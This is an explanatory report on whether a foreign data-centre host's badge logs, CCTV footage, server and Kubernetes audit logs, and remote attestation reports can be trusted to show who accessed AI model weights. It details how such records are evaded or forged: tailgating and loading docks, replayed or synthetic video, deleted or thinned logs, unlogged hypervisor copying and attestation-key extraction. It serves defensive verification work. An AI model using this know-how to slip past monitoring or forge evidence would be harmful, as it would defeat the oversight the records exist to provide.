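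Falsifying a log convincingly also takes some care. To remove one visit to Hall 2, the host may have to delete entries from the outer gate, the lobby and the hall door, along with any "held open" warnings. The controllers may also keep their own copies of these events. An employee working alone could easily miss an entry. Management has more time and can give orders to whoever looks after each system, so a consistent log is only weak evidence that management hasn't altered it.

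### Ways in that leave no card entry

The host may not need to falsify anything, since people can get into a hall without the log recording a card of their own. Common ways include:

- Tailgating, or following a colleague through the door. Beyond the colleague's card, the log shows at most a warning that the door stayed open too long.
- Mechanical keys, which many buildings keep for emergencies. A door sensor may report a forced door, provided that the door has one and nobody has disabled the alarm.
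- Loading docks, where staff often open a wide door from the inside. One card entry, or none, may cover a whole delivery crew and a lorry.
- Doors released by an alarm. The controllers in CISA's advisory take in fire-alarm signals as well as badge data, and a fire alarm commonly unlocks doors so that people can escape. The log may show the alarm but not who went through while the doors were open.
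- Exit buttons, which let a person inside open the door for someone outside. The system that Trellix tested did not log exits at all.

Loading docks matter most to a chip maker or an export-control agency, because a rack of servers is too heavy to carry out by hand. The developer has more reason to worry about tailgating and keys, since one person can carry out a drive containing a copy of the weights.

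The host can also arrange these occasions, for example by scheduling a fire drill at two in the morning. The drill would be unusual, but the badge log would record it accurately. A booth that admits one person at a time makes tailgating much harder, but it doesn't stop someone who has a key to another door.

### Which claims can the log contradict?

A badge log is most useful when it contains an entry that the host would prefer to hide. The host could have removed such an entry, so it is probably genuine, or at least the host didn't invent it. An entry that supports the host's account deserves much less weight.

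| Host's claim | Can its own badge log contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody used a card at Hall 2 last night | Yes, if the log contains an accepted card |
| Only six people's cards open Hall 2 | Yes, if a seventh card opened it |
| This is the log we sent you in March | Yes, if the developer kept the March copy |
| Two people always enter together | Sometimes: a single entry raises a question, but two entries may be one person with two cards |
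| Nobody entered Hall 2 last night | Only if there is an entry; an empty log proves little |
| The owner of card 48213 was carrying it | No, except where the same card appears in two distant places at once |
| Someone cloned the card | No, although modern cards make the claim less believable |
| Nobody opened rack 14 | Only if the rack has an electronic lock that recorded an opening |

The first claim, "Nobody used a card", can be true when the fifth, "Nobody entered", is false, because people can also get in with a key, through a loading dock or by following someone else. A developer that asks only for the badge log will usually get evidence about the first claim and may take it as evidence about the fifth.

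Even an entry that looks bad for the host is not conclusive. On a system like the old exos, a disgruntled employee could have forged it to embarrass the host, or someone could have used a cloned card without the owner's knowledge. But it gives the developer a door, a time and a card number that the host then has to explain. An empty log gives the developer nothing specific to ask about, even if somebody deleted the entries.

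## Can video show who was in the room?

Video can show who was carrying card 48213 and whether anyone followed them in, which a badge log can't. But the camera has to be pointing at the right place, its recorder has to be working, and the developer has to request the footage before it is erased. The host usually controls the camera and recorder and can stall when the developer asks for footage, and most failures look like ordinary neglect.

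### From the lens to the archive

A typical camera compresses its video and sends it over the building's network to a recorder, a computer with many disks. Guards watch the live video. When the disks fill up, the recorder writes over the oldest footage, so important footage is lost unless someone has archived it. Keeping a second copy doesn't always preserve footage for longer. For example, under Verkada's *Data retention policy* for its internet-connected cameras, the system deletes old footage from the camera and the cloud together.

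Three months is a common retention period for video. Microsoft's *Datacenter physical access security* gives a minimum of 90 days unless local law differs. *CCTV Policy* (2026), from the British operator Node4, sets 92 days and cites the payment-card industry's security standard. That standard, reproduced in WithPCI's *9.2.1.1 Individual physical access to sensitive areas within the CDE is monitored*, requires at least three months of data from cameras or door controls, so a host can comply without cameras. Nexcess' *Video surveillance policy* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 90 days, depending on the site and on who controls the cameras.

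Camera coverage varies more than footage retention. Microsoft says it has cameras on the front and back of every rack. Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments* provides for one camera in a rented cage, pointed at the cage door. The tenant must order views of particular rows or cabinets separately. With only the standard camera, the developer could see who entered the cage but probably not who opened rack 14.

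Equinix records around the clock. Other systems save disk space by recording only when the picture changes, so a quiet hour leaves no footage, just like an hour when the camera was unplugged. The developer would need the camera's status records to tell the two apart. If the sensitivity is badly set, the system can also miss someone at the edge of the picture.

Even good footage may never reach a developer in California. If a Node4 customer asks about an incident, Node4's staff watch the footage and tell the customer what it shows. They may invite the customer to the site to see a redacted version, but they release a copy only if the police formally request it. There are decent privacy reasons for this, but a developer abroad would mostly be relying on the host's description of the video.

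### Failures that need no forgery

Data centres rarely publish their camera failures, so the best-documented case comes from a jail. The financier Jeffrey Epstein died in federal custody in New York on 10 August 2019. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2023) found that nearly all the cameras in and around his unit had been showing live pictures without recording them since late July. According to a page of the full report, copied on the website Epstein Docs, the cause was a disk failure on 29 July that affected about half the jail's cameras. Staff noticed the failure on 8 August. Until then, the cameras would have seemed to work to anyone looking at the monitors, and no prison policy required staff to check that they could record, according to another page of the report on the site Epstein Files.

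The inspector general found no evidence contradicting the FBI's conclusion that the death was not a crime. However, staff had falsified the paper records of their rounds and prisoner counts to hide their absence, without needing to alter the video.

A data-centre host could suffer the same disk failure, or pretend to. A contract requiring the host to send a short recorded clip every week would at least expose a long failure early.

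A badly aimed or blocked camera is harder to notice. If a technician knocks it a few degrees off, or somebody installs a tall cabinet in front of it, the recorder still stores continuous, genuine footage of the wrong thing. The developer should keep a reference picture of each view.

If the host delays long enough, the footage will be overwritten. Suppose the developer finds a suspicious login 60 days after the event and the host takes five weeks to answer. A system that keeps footage for 90 days will have erased the recording of that night by then. If the developer immediately asks in writing for particular hours to be preserved, the host can still let them be erased, but it can no longer call the deletion routine.

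### Looped, edited and synthetic footage

In a replay, someone feeds the recorder old footage in place of the live picture, either by taking over the camera's software or by tapping its cable. *SurFi* (2019) argues that detecting this from the video alone is impractical because genuine footage of an empty corridor looks nearly the same from one hour to the next. It instead compares the video with Wi-Fi signals, which people disturb as they move. If the Wi-Fi shows movement at 02:14 but the video shows an empty corridor, the video may be a replay. This works well against an outsider who controls only the camera, but a host would normally own the Wi-Fi equipment too.

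Lighting offers another check. Lamps on mains power flicker at 100 or 120 times a second, and this rate drifts slightly with the electricity grid. Some cameras pick up the flicker as faint bands, so footage from another night may carry the wrong pattern. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) counts a detected pattern as evidence that footage is authentic, but doesn't count a missing one as evidence of tampering, because compression can easily remove the pattern.

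Outsiders have obtained information about cameras in data centres. In February 2023, Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* described intrusions at operators based in China and Singapore. DatacenterDynamics' *Customer data stolen from GDS and STT GDC* identified the operators as GDS and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. The intruder had a list of surveillance cameras with their video-stream identifiers and fairly simple passwords. They had also taken over an email account used to register visitors, which could expose the names of customers' staff.

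DatacenterDynamics called 30,000 cameras "compromised", which may be too strong, since Resecurity published no evidence that anyone had watched the streams or altered a recording, and the operators gave it no feedback about the cameras. GDS confirmed a 2021 breach of a customer support website, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers compromised Asia-based data centers*. ST Telemedia said it had observed no unauthorised access and that the system in question was only a ticketing tool. The main consequence for a developer is that a host can more believably blame hackers for strange footage.

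Editing is most likely when somebody exports a clip from the recorder. Most forensic software is trained on images other than surveillance footage, and *SurFITR* (2026) found that existing tools did worse on subtle changes to surveillance-style images. Training on such images helped substantially. But traces of editing are weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest people routinely edit exports.

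In July 2025 the FBI released video from one of the jail cameras that had kept recording, and viewers noticed a jump just before midnight. Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the old system reset itself every night and always lost the same minute. CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* describes documents that point to a different cause. The FBI had destroyed its master copy, so an agent re-recorded another copy from a screen, and the recording missed 62 seconds. A specialist then trimmed the result in editing software and changed the shape of the picture. Bondi's explanation seems to have come from a theory that this specialist had been unable to test.

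The official explanation for the gap was wrong, but when Congress released a fuller version in September 2025, the missing minute showed nothing notable. So if a host explains a gap badly, the developer should ask for another copy before concluding that the host removed something.

A host could also generate footage of an empty aisle, or of a technician who was never there. Results on detecting synthetic video vary widely. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4% accuracy on video from generators its detector was not trained on. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), two general video classifiers averaged about 52 and 56 on closed-source generators, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *RobustSora* (2025) found that removing the generators' watermarks lowered detectors' scores by five to eight percentage points, and a dishonest host would presumably remove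 them.

*AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reports a detector that reached 97% on one category of synthetic video but only about 37% on a category of clips generated from a still image. The lower figure is the most worrying because a host could generate such clips from as many genuine stills of its own aisles as it wants.

Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use on all of a building's footage. A camera produces 96 fifteen-minute clips a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, matching EA-Swin's overall error rate, a building with 200 cameras would generate about 500 false alarms daily. Detection makes more sense for a single disputed clip, where it can add to other evidence but not settle the matter.

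### How a camera signs its video

Signing avoids much of this guesswork. The camera signs the video as it records, and a viewer later checks whether anything has changed. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), from an industry body that sets common standards for security cameras, describes the process in detail:

1. The camera divides its compressed video into groups of frames. Each group opens with a complete picture, *I*, and the later frames depend on it.
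2. The camera computes the hash of the complete picture, *h* = *H(I)*. For every later frame *F* in the group it computes *H(h, H(F))*, which ties the frame to its opening picture.
3. It lists these hashes in a small document, along with a hash of the whole list, the start and end times, a running counter and the hash of the previous group's opening picture.
4. Secure hardware in the camera signs the document with a private key. The camera inserts the document and signature into the video, where ordinary players ignore them.
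5. The viewer's software checks the camera's certificate against one obtained separately from the manufacturer. It then checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.

ONVIF recommends splitting any group longer than five seconds, so signatures come often. If somebody paints a technician out of one frame, its hash no longer matches, and they can't sign a corrected list without the key. If they cut ten minutes from the middle, the counter jumps and the next group refers to a picture that isn't there. The software reports one of four results:

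| Result | What the software found | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Every frame matches, in order | |
| Authentic with missing units | What remains matches, but pieces are missing | The network lost data |
| Not signed | The video contains no signatures | Signing was off, or the export removed them |
| Not authentic | Anything else | The export lost some signatures |

The last few seconds of a clip may also lack a signature, because each signature arrives after the frames it covers. ONVIF acknowledges that anyone can remove the signatures from signed video. A host with something to hide could therefore send an unsigned copy, so a developer should agree with the host beforehand that unsigned footage counts as missing.

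Signing also conflicts with privacy. If the host blurs other customers' staff, as Node4 may, the changed frames no longer match their signatures. A screen recording like the FBI's loses all the signatures. The host would have to let someone check the signed original, perhaps an auditor both sides trust.

Axis, a camera manufacturer, says in *Signed video* that most video management systems sign footage only when they receive it, which leaves time to alter it on the way from the camera. Axis offers signing inside the camera, with a key unique to each device. The industry-wide version is newer. ONVIF said in its *Media Signing Add-on* that it expected to finalise the requirements for certified products at the end of 2026, so a developer can't assume that an existing building has certified products.

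### What a valid signature leaves open

ONVIF guarantees only that nobody has manipulated the video since it left the device. If somebody places a screen in front of the lens, the camera signs a picture of the screen. It would also have signed genuine video of the dummy servers in the alleged warehouse scheme. Some signing devices are separate encoders that convert the picture from another camera, and these would sign a replay sent over the cable.

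The clock is a weak point, as in a badge system. The camera writes the times into the signed document, but a host that administers the camera can normally set its clock. If the developer has continuous footage, the counter helps them detect a clip substituted from another night, because the clip won't fit between the groups before and after it. If they have only a single exported clip, they have no surrounding groups to compare it with.

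It also matters who issued the signing key, because ONVIF lets the camera's owner install one, although the manufacturer's key must still sign the certificate information in the stream. The developer should check both keys and get a list of the cameras' serial numbers before any dispute. Otherwise the host could send validly signed footage from a similar aisle elsewhere.

Even faultless footage of Hall 2's main entrance doesn't rule out a visit through the loading dock, because a signature can't show that the room has no second door.

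### Whose camera is it?

Many of these problems shrink if the developer owns the camera, an arrangement nuclear inspectors have long used. The developer then chooses the view, sets the clock, controls the signing key, decides how long to keep the footage, and doesn't have to ask the host for a copy.

Equinix lets tenants apply to install cameras in their own space. The cameras may not show anything outside that space or use a microphone. Tenants must first complete a privacy assessment because the footage contains personal data about Equinix's staff, as Jantzen explains in *Can I deploy my own CCTV security equipment or biometric reader* on the company's forum. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company has no floor space of its own, so it would have to negotiate for a camera from scratch.

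The host still controls the building. Its staff can cover the lens, cut the power or unplug the network cable, and they know which parts of the room the camera misses. If the developer watched the feed, it would quickly notice a blocked lens, but it would still have to work out whether someone had blocked it on purpose or a technician had left a ladder in the way.

The host's camera is also worth keeping, pointed at the same door as the developer's. If at 02:14 the host's recording shows an empty aisle and the developer's shows a technician at rack 14, the host has to explain the contradiction.

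## Can administrators erase or rewrite server and cluster logs?

An administrator with full control of a machine can usually erase or rewrite any log stored on it. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on what other machines recorded and who runs them. An AI cluster keeps logs in many places, so a lone administrator would find it hard to erase or alter them all, though a host that runs every layer would find it much easier.

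### Which parts of a cluster keep a log?

The earlier sample entry, `02:21:50, admin-07, node 14-03, console login, success`, would come from the server's operating system, which people log in to. Several other systems can access the same data without that login.

Kubernetes, a widely used program for running clusters, assigns jobs to servers. Its control plane receives requests and carries them out. The hypervisor can pause a customer's virtual machine or copy it, normally along with everything in its memory. The storage system holds the weight files, and switches and routers carry them between machines.

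The management controller, the least familiar layer, is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that keeps working when the server is off. An administrator can use it to start the server, see its screen from another room or reinstall the operating system.

The table describes a typical rented cluster, in which the host owns the machines and the developer is the tenant.

| Layer | What its log can show | Who can switch logging off | Can the tenant see it? |
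|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system in the tenant's virtual machine | Logins, programs started | Tenant's administrators | Yes |
| Operating system of the physical server | The same, for the host's staff | Host's administrators | Not usually |
| Kubernetes control plane | Requests to start jobs or read stored passwords | Whoever runs the control plane | If the tenant runs it, or the host shares the log |
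| Hypervisor | Virtual machines started, copied or moved | Host | No |
| Storage | Files read, copied or deleted | Host | Often only the tenant's own requests |
| Network devices | Connections, changes to settings | Host | Rarely |
| Management controller | Power changes, remote sessions, new firmware | Host | No |

In a colocation building, the developer can run nearly all of these layers itself, but not the building's network. This is one of the best reasons to choose colocation.

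Having so many logs helps because they can contradict each other. If the storage system records somebody reading 300 gigabytes at 02:30, and the operating system has no record of a login that night, the host needs to explain the discrepancy. But the developer will only notice it if they can see both logs.

### What does Kubernetes write down?

Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes a log that can show who made a request, when, from where and what it affected. The control plane compares each request with a list of rules called the audit policy. The first matching rule sets one of four levels of detail.

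Suppose `admin-07` starts a job named `index-rebuild` and attaches the storage volume that holds the weights.

| Level | What the developer would learn from the log |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | `admin-07` created a job called `index-rebuild` at 02:24 |
| Request | The same, plus the full description of the job, including the volume attached to it |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus the cluster's reply |

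At the Metadata level, this would look like routine maintenance. But when somebody reads a stored password, the most detailed level can copy the password into the log, so a careful administrator may choose Metadata for the requests that interest the developer most.

The order of the rules matters as much as the levels. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation sensibly skips some routine requests from the cluster's own components, because recording them would swamp the log. But a broad exemption near the top overrides every stricter rule below it, so a developer who sees that the last rule is "log everything else" could badly misjudge what the policy covers.

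A Kubernetes control plane logs no events if the operator starts it without a policy file. Even with a file, a request that matches no rule goes unrecorded, because *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* gives None as the default level. So an empty log may mean only that nobody set up logging.

The operator also chooses whether the entries go to a file on the control plane's own disk, where the operator sets how many days to keep them, or to a system elsewhere. When Kubernetes sends them elsewhere, it normally collects them in a buffer that holds 10,000 events by default, and it drops any that overflow. It also counts events dropped because of export errors, and an honest host could use that count to explain a gap. Under a stricter setting, Kubernetes refuses any request whose arrival it can't log. A company that sells computing time has a reason to avoid that setting, since a logging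 fault could stop its customers' work.

Whoever runs the control plane makes all these choices. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* describes the same levels and first-match rule for Google's managed Kubernetes service. A developer who rents that service relies on Google's choices instead of a local host's.

The developer can ask for the policy file and its change history. It can also start a harmless job every week and check that the job appears in the log. The weekly test would catch a host that had switched logging off for everyone, but not one that had exempted a single administrator.

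Even a perfect Kubernetes log covers only requests made through Kubernetes, so it would not show someone logging in to a server directly or copying a virtual machine through the hypervisor.

### What does each kind of tampering leave behind?

An administrator who wants to keep an event out of the logs can delete a log, edit single entries, lower the logging level beforehand, or work at a layer that doesn't log. These methods leave very different traces.

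Deleting a whole log is the crudest way to tamper with it and often the easiest to spot. When someone clears the Windows security log, for example, Windows records the clearing as event 1102. Many other systems don't record the deletion, but it still leaves a gap in the records.

Many server logs are plain text files, and an administrator with full control can change or remove a single line. The file may show no gap or other sign of the edit afterwards. The best evidence of tampering is usually an earlier copy on a system the administrator doesn't control, or a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Without either, an investigator has to look for mismatches with other logs, such as a logout with no matching login.

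An administrator who lowers the logging level prevents some events or details from being recorded. Entries keep arriving, but with less detail or with fewer of a certain kind. The changed settings are evidence of this. A Kubernetes control plane normally reads its audit policy when it starts, so changing the policy usually requires a restart, which other logs may record. A sharp drop in the daily number of entries is also suspicious if the cluster's workload stays the same.

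An administrator who works at an unlogged layer doesn't need to tamper with any records. Copying data through the hypervisor needn't create an entry inside the virtual machine, and the tenant's log remains complete and accurate. Any trace has to appear at another layer, for example as a jump in network traffic when the copy leaves.

| Method | What the log looks like afterwards | Where a trace may remain | A host's likely innocent explanation |
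|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the log | Empty, or with a gap | A notice of clearing; copies elsewhere | The disk was full |
| Editing an entry | Normal | An earlier copy; mismatches with other logs | The clocks disagreed |
| Lowering the level | Continuous but thinner | Settings history; a restart; fewer entries | The log was slowing the cluster |
| Working at a layer that doesn't log | Complete and accurate | Other layers only | None needed |

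A lone administrator is most likely to be caught using the first two methods, because the original entries may already have reached a colleague's system. The last two suit management better, because it can describe a lower logging level as a cost saving and put the decision in writing months before it matters.

### Intruders who cleared logs

The best-documented cases of log tampering involve intruders who gained administrator privileges. On 7 February 2024, CISA, other American agencies and their partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a report on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

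The group mostly used stolen accounts and the tools already on victims' machines, so its activity resembled ordinary administration. In some cases it may have avoided using the accounts outside working hours. It also selectively deleted logs, including Windows event logs. The agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

The clean-up was incomplete. In one case, investigators recovered a command history showing that the intruders had exported the record of successful logins, apparently to study who normally logged in and when. The disk's index also contained traces of another file they had created and deleted. CISA advises organisations to investigate every 1102 entry, because organisations rarely have reason to clear these logs and the group is known to do so.

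The advisory also reports that the intruders had the ability to access the surveillance system at some critical infrastructure sites. A developer that treats video and server logs as separate sources of evidence should therefore check whether the same administrator accounts can access both.

The second case involves network equipment. On 27 August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025), which describes intrusions that overlap with those the security industry attributes to a group called Salt Typhoon. The intruders had been active since at least 2021 and concentrated on telecoms companies' large routers. CISA (2025) notes that these routers are often difficult to monitor.

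These intruders used three of the four methods. They deleted logs, possibly while restoring old settings to hide their changes. They switched off logging, or stopped routers from sending their logs to a central server. They also worked inside a container, an isolated software environment on some Cisco routers, because operators rarely monitor it. The advisory doesn't report them rewriting individual entries, but some of their techniques made the original entries misleading. For example, a router could record a remote intruder's connection as coming from a local address.

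NSA and its partners tell operators of these routers not to rely on the routers' own logs. They recommend comparing those logs with records of administrators' commands, the container's logs and traffic measurements taken outside the device. If a router was already sending its log elsewhere, the last entries to arrive may show someone clearing the local copy or turning off forwarding.

Both advisories come from agencies that worked on the investigations, and they are good evidence that people with administrator powers tamper with logs. They don't show how often the tampering succeeds, because the agencies could describe only intrusions that somebody had discovered, and neither advisory counts the victims whose logs couldn't be recovered.

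### The theft that Microsoft couldn't explain

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group called Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Nobody is known to have erased anything in this case. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, explains how the State Department discovered the intrusion and how much Microsoft still didn't know nine months later.

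The group had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's mail service lets in users who present a token, a small signed file confirming who they are. With the key, the group could sign its own tokens. Because of a separate flaw, these tokens also worked on government and business mailboxes.

Microsoft's identity system did not issue these tokens, so it had no issuance to log. The mail service accepted them as valid but still logged which messages were opened. This is close to the fourth method above, since the group avoided logging at one layer but left entries at another.

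The State Department caught the intrusion because it could read the second log, a record of mailbox access that came with the premium licence it had paid for. Customers without that licence could not see the log. The department's staff had written their own alert for odd patterns in it, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The Commerce Department learned that it was a victim when Microsoft told it a week later.

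Microsoft produced the log that exposed the intrusion, so the log wasn't strictly independent evidence. But the State Department could read it directly and had the advantage of knowing what normal use of its own mailboxes looked like. A developer has the same advantage over its host, because it knows when its staff have a reason to access the weights.

Microsoft did much worse at explaining how the key was stolen. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the group had probably taken the key during a break-in in 2021, from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had "no evidence or logs" showing that the key had been in such a file or had been taken in one. Microsoft realised soon after publication that its statement was inaccurate but didn't correct it until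 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

How long Microsoft kept its logs also limited what anyone could establish. The first known mailbox access was on 15 May, but the board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. The group's earlier break-in at Microsoft was two years old by then.

The board did not accuse Microsoft of hiding logs and thanked it for cooperating fully. If anything, this makes the case more worrying for a developer, because a wealthy company with a strong reason to find the answer couldn't find it without the records, and a smaller host abroad could truthfully give the same explanation. The board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default at no extra charge. Microsoft responded that it would "implement even more robust sensors and logs", according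 to Fortune (2024).

### A disputed case in Washington

The case closest to an order from management is still an allegation. In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who worked in IT at the US National Labor Relations Board, sent Congress a whistleblower disclosure about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The board investigates unfair treatment of workers and holds sensitive information about unions and companies.

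Berulis said colleagues had told him that DOGE staff demanded accounts with almost unrestricted power to read, copy and alter data. According to NPR (2025), an IT employee suggested setting up the accounts so the agency could track their use, and the IT staff were told to stay out of DOGE's way. The disclosure also says someone had manually switched off monitoring and alerting systems. Berulis reported seeing data leave the agency's case management system, then a large spike in traffic leaving the network.

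The agency denied this. Its spokesman, Tim Bearese, said that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems, and that the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that the disclosure included forensic data and records of conversations with colleagues. FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* (2025) reports that the agency confirmed in May that its inspector general was investigating. The agency refused FedScoop's requests for related records because of that inquiry.

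The two sides disagree about whether the accounts were ever granted, which an audit log should show. But if somebody did switch off the tracking, the log would have no entries for those accounts, just as if they had never existed. An internal investigation that relied mainly on that log could report in good faith that it found no breach. The traffic spike is more useful evidence because it comes from another layer, but on its own it doesn't show who caused it or what was in the data.

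A developer could face the same dispute with a host. If the contract only requires the host to hand over its logs, the host can comply by handing over an empty log. The contract also needs to specify what the host must record, and to treat an unannounced change to the logging settings as a breach in itself.

### Machines that nobody can log in to

Some designers have tried to solve the problem by removing the administrator's general login, so that nobody can open a session on the server to read the customer's data or rewrite the log. The two best-known examples are Amazon's Nitro and Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

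Nitro is the hardware and software beneath Amazon's current cloud servers. Amazon moved much of the hypervisor's work onto separate cards with their own processors. It says that its staff cannot log in to the machines that run customers' workloads. Staff maintain them through a limited set of commands. Amazon says that each command requires authorisation, that the system always logs its use, and that none gives access to customers' data on the machine.

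Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine these claims in late 2022. NCC Group reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. It reviewed the architecture but did not inspect the servers in any particular building. The report is decent evidence that the design makes sense, but developers can't use it to check whether a given machine follows the design today. Amazon also still holds the log of its staff's commands.

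Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers have no remote login or general debugging tools. They can send out log entries only of types that Apple has specified in advance, which protects users but leaves investigators less to examine.

Apple's claims are easier for outsiders to check. It publishes the software its servers run, and a user's device is designed to refuse any server that can't prove it is running a published version. In October 2024 Apple gave researchers tools for running that software on their own computers, released the source code of some parts, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Anyone with the right skills can therefore look for a hidden login without being chosen by Apple. However, researchers can't learn the condition of a server in Apple's data centre by studying the software on their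 own computers.

Both designs move the power to whoever approves new software, because a company that can sign an update can in principle sign one that restores the login. Apple's publication rule would expose such an update to anyone who examined it. Customers of Amazon would depend more on Amazon's internal controls and on its contract, which promises that nobody can log in.

Physical access weakens the promise further. A technician at the rack can cut the power, remove a drive or swap a component without logging in. Encryption should make a stolen drive useless, but someone with enough time and equipment may be able to tap the connections between the chips. Apple says that, to guard against physical tampering, it photographs the components of each server in fine detail during manufacture, seals the case with a tamper switch, and checks the server again on arrival, with an outside observer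 monitoring the process.

These precautions work best when the company that designed the server also controls the building. Amazon installs some Nitro-based racks, called Outposts, on other companies' premises, but the customer is then responsible for physical security. If the customer puts the rack in a foreign host's data centre, the host's guards and technicians can physically reach it.

Amazon and Apple designed their systems for their own services, so most overseas hosts can't buy either one for an ordinary cluster of AI chips. A host could build something similar by removing general logins from its servers and publishing the software. The developer would then have no login records to check, so its main evidence would be an attestation report showing that the machine was running the version without a login.

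## Can a host forge a remote attestation report?

A host usually can't forge an attestation report through software alone, but it has a much better chance if it opens the server. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from fully updated Intel machines with less than $1,000 of equipment and use them to sign any report they liked. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these security features, and neither has promised a fix for the processors now in use.

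Developers often keep sensitive data encrypted and release the decryption key to a server only after its attestation report passes the checks. If a developer protects its weights this way, a host that can forge the report can also get the key and decrypt the weights.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The details differ between makers. AMD's version for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP, and Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how it works:

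1. Each processor contains its own secret number, the root seed. A small security processor on the same chip uses the seed to derive the attestation key.
2. When the server starts, permanent code in the chip checks AMD's signature on the firmware and loads it. The attestation key depends on the firmware's version number as well as on the seed.
3. When the host starts the developer's virtual machine, the security processor computes a hash of what is in the machine's memory at that moment. This hash is the measurement.
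4. The developer sends a nonce, and software in the virtual machine passes it on with a request for a report.
5. The security processor puts the measurement, the firmware version and the nonce into a report and signs it.
6. The developer checks the signature against a chain of certificates leading back to AMD. It then checks the nonce and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected.

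In the sample entry from earlier, `initial state 9f2c…e1` is the measurement and `report data 51ab…08` holds the nonce.

The version number matters because old firmware often has known flaws, and a host can reinstall it. AMD's earlier design gave each chip one fixed key. A host could load old firmware, extract the key and then sign reports that falsely listed new firmware.

SEV-SNP prevents this by hashing the seed repeatedly. In simplified form, let *s*<sub>255</sub> be the root seed. The chip computes *s*<sub>254</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>255</sub>), then *s*<sub>253</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>254</sub>), and so on. Firmware with version number 7 receives *s*<sub>7</sub>. It can get *s*<sub>6</sub> by hashing once more, but it can't feasibly reverse the hash to get *s*<sub>8</sub>. So a host that breaks into version 7 can forge reports for version 7 and anything older, but not for the repaired version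 8.

Intel's two schemes are SGX, which protects an enclave (a walled-off part of a single program), and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Both depend on a key that Intel has certified for each processor, which is used to certify the key that signs the reports. Intel's own enclaves handle these keys, and the contents of an enclave are stored encrypted in the server's ordinary memory, so anyone who defeats the memory encryption can reach the keys. AMD's security processor, by contrast, has its own memory inside the chip.

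### Why the GPU's report depends on the CPU's

AI models mostly run on GPUs, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign their own attestation reports, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia. But a GPU gets its data and instructions from a program on the CPU, so Nvidia's version of confidential computing needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine requests the GPU's report and then exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

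The developer needs both reports. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU has its protections switched on, and the CPU's report shows that the software using the GPU is the software the developer chose. If the CPU's report is false, that software may be the host's. The host's software could then pass on a genuine report from a GPU in another computer while the developer's work runs on an unprotected GPU.

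### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report does not show where the machine is, who is near it, or whether somebody has attached a device to it. The chip measures software, so physically tampering with the machine does not change the measurement.

The report also provides no evidence about the past. Today's report from rack 14 will look the same even if someone copied the weights from a different server last month, or if the host keeps a second copy on an undisclosed machine.

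Even for the machine in question, the measurement describes the software only as it was when it started. If an intruder exploits a flaw in that software an hour later, a new report may still contain the same measurement. The developer also has to know which measurement to expect. A report that contains `9f2c…e1` is useful only to someone who has examined the software with that hash, or who trusts someone who has.

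### What stops an administrator at a keyboard?

An administrator of a badge system can use their ordinary privileges to add false entries. Forging an attestation report is much harder, even for an administrator who controls the operating system and the hypervisor.

| What the administrator tries | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Changing the developer's software before it starts | The measurement changes |
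| Editing a genuine report | The signature no longer matches |
| Sending last week's report again | It contains the wrong nonce |
| Signing a report with a new key | The maker has issued no certificate for that key |
| Reinstalling old firmware | The report shows the old version |
| Reading the attestation key | The processor blocks access, even for the operating system |

The last row matters most, since somebody with the key can ignore the others. It depends on the processor having no flaw that exposes the key, and researchers have found such flaws. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes a software attack that read the memory of Intel's signing enclave and obtained the attestation key. Makers can often repair a software flaw with an update, and the developer can then check the version in the report to see whether the host has installed it.

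Shen and Qin found that a firmware update is not enough to prevent forgery on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Using software alone, they extracted the root seed, from which they could derive the attestation key for every firmware version. The attack requires full administrator control of the server, including the ability to replace its firmware. With the seed, the attacker can forge valid reports for any version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

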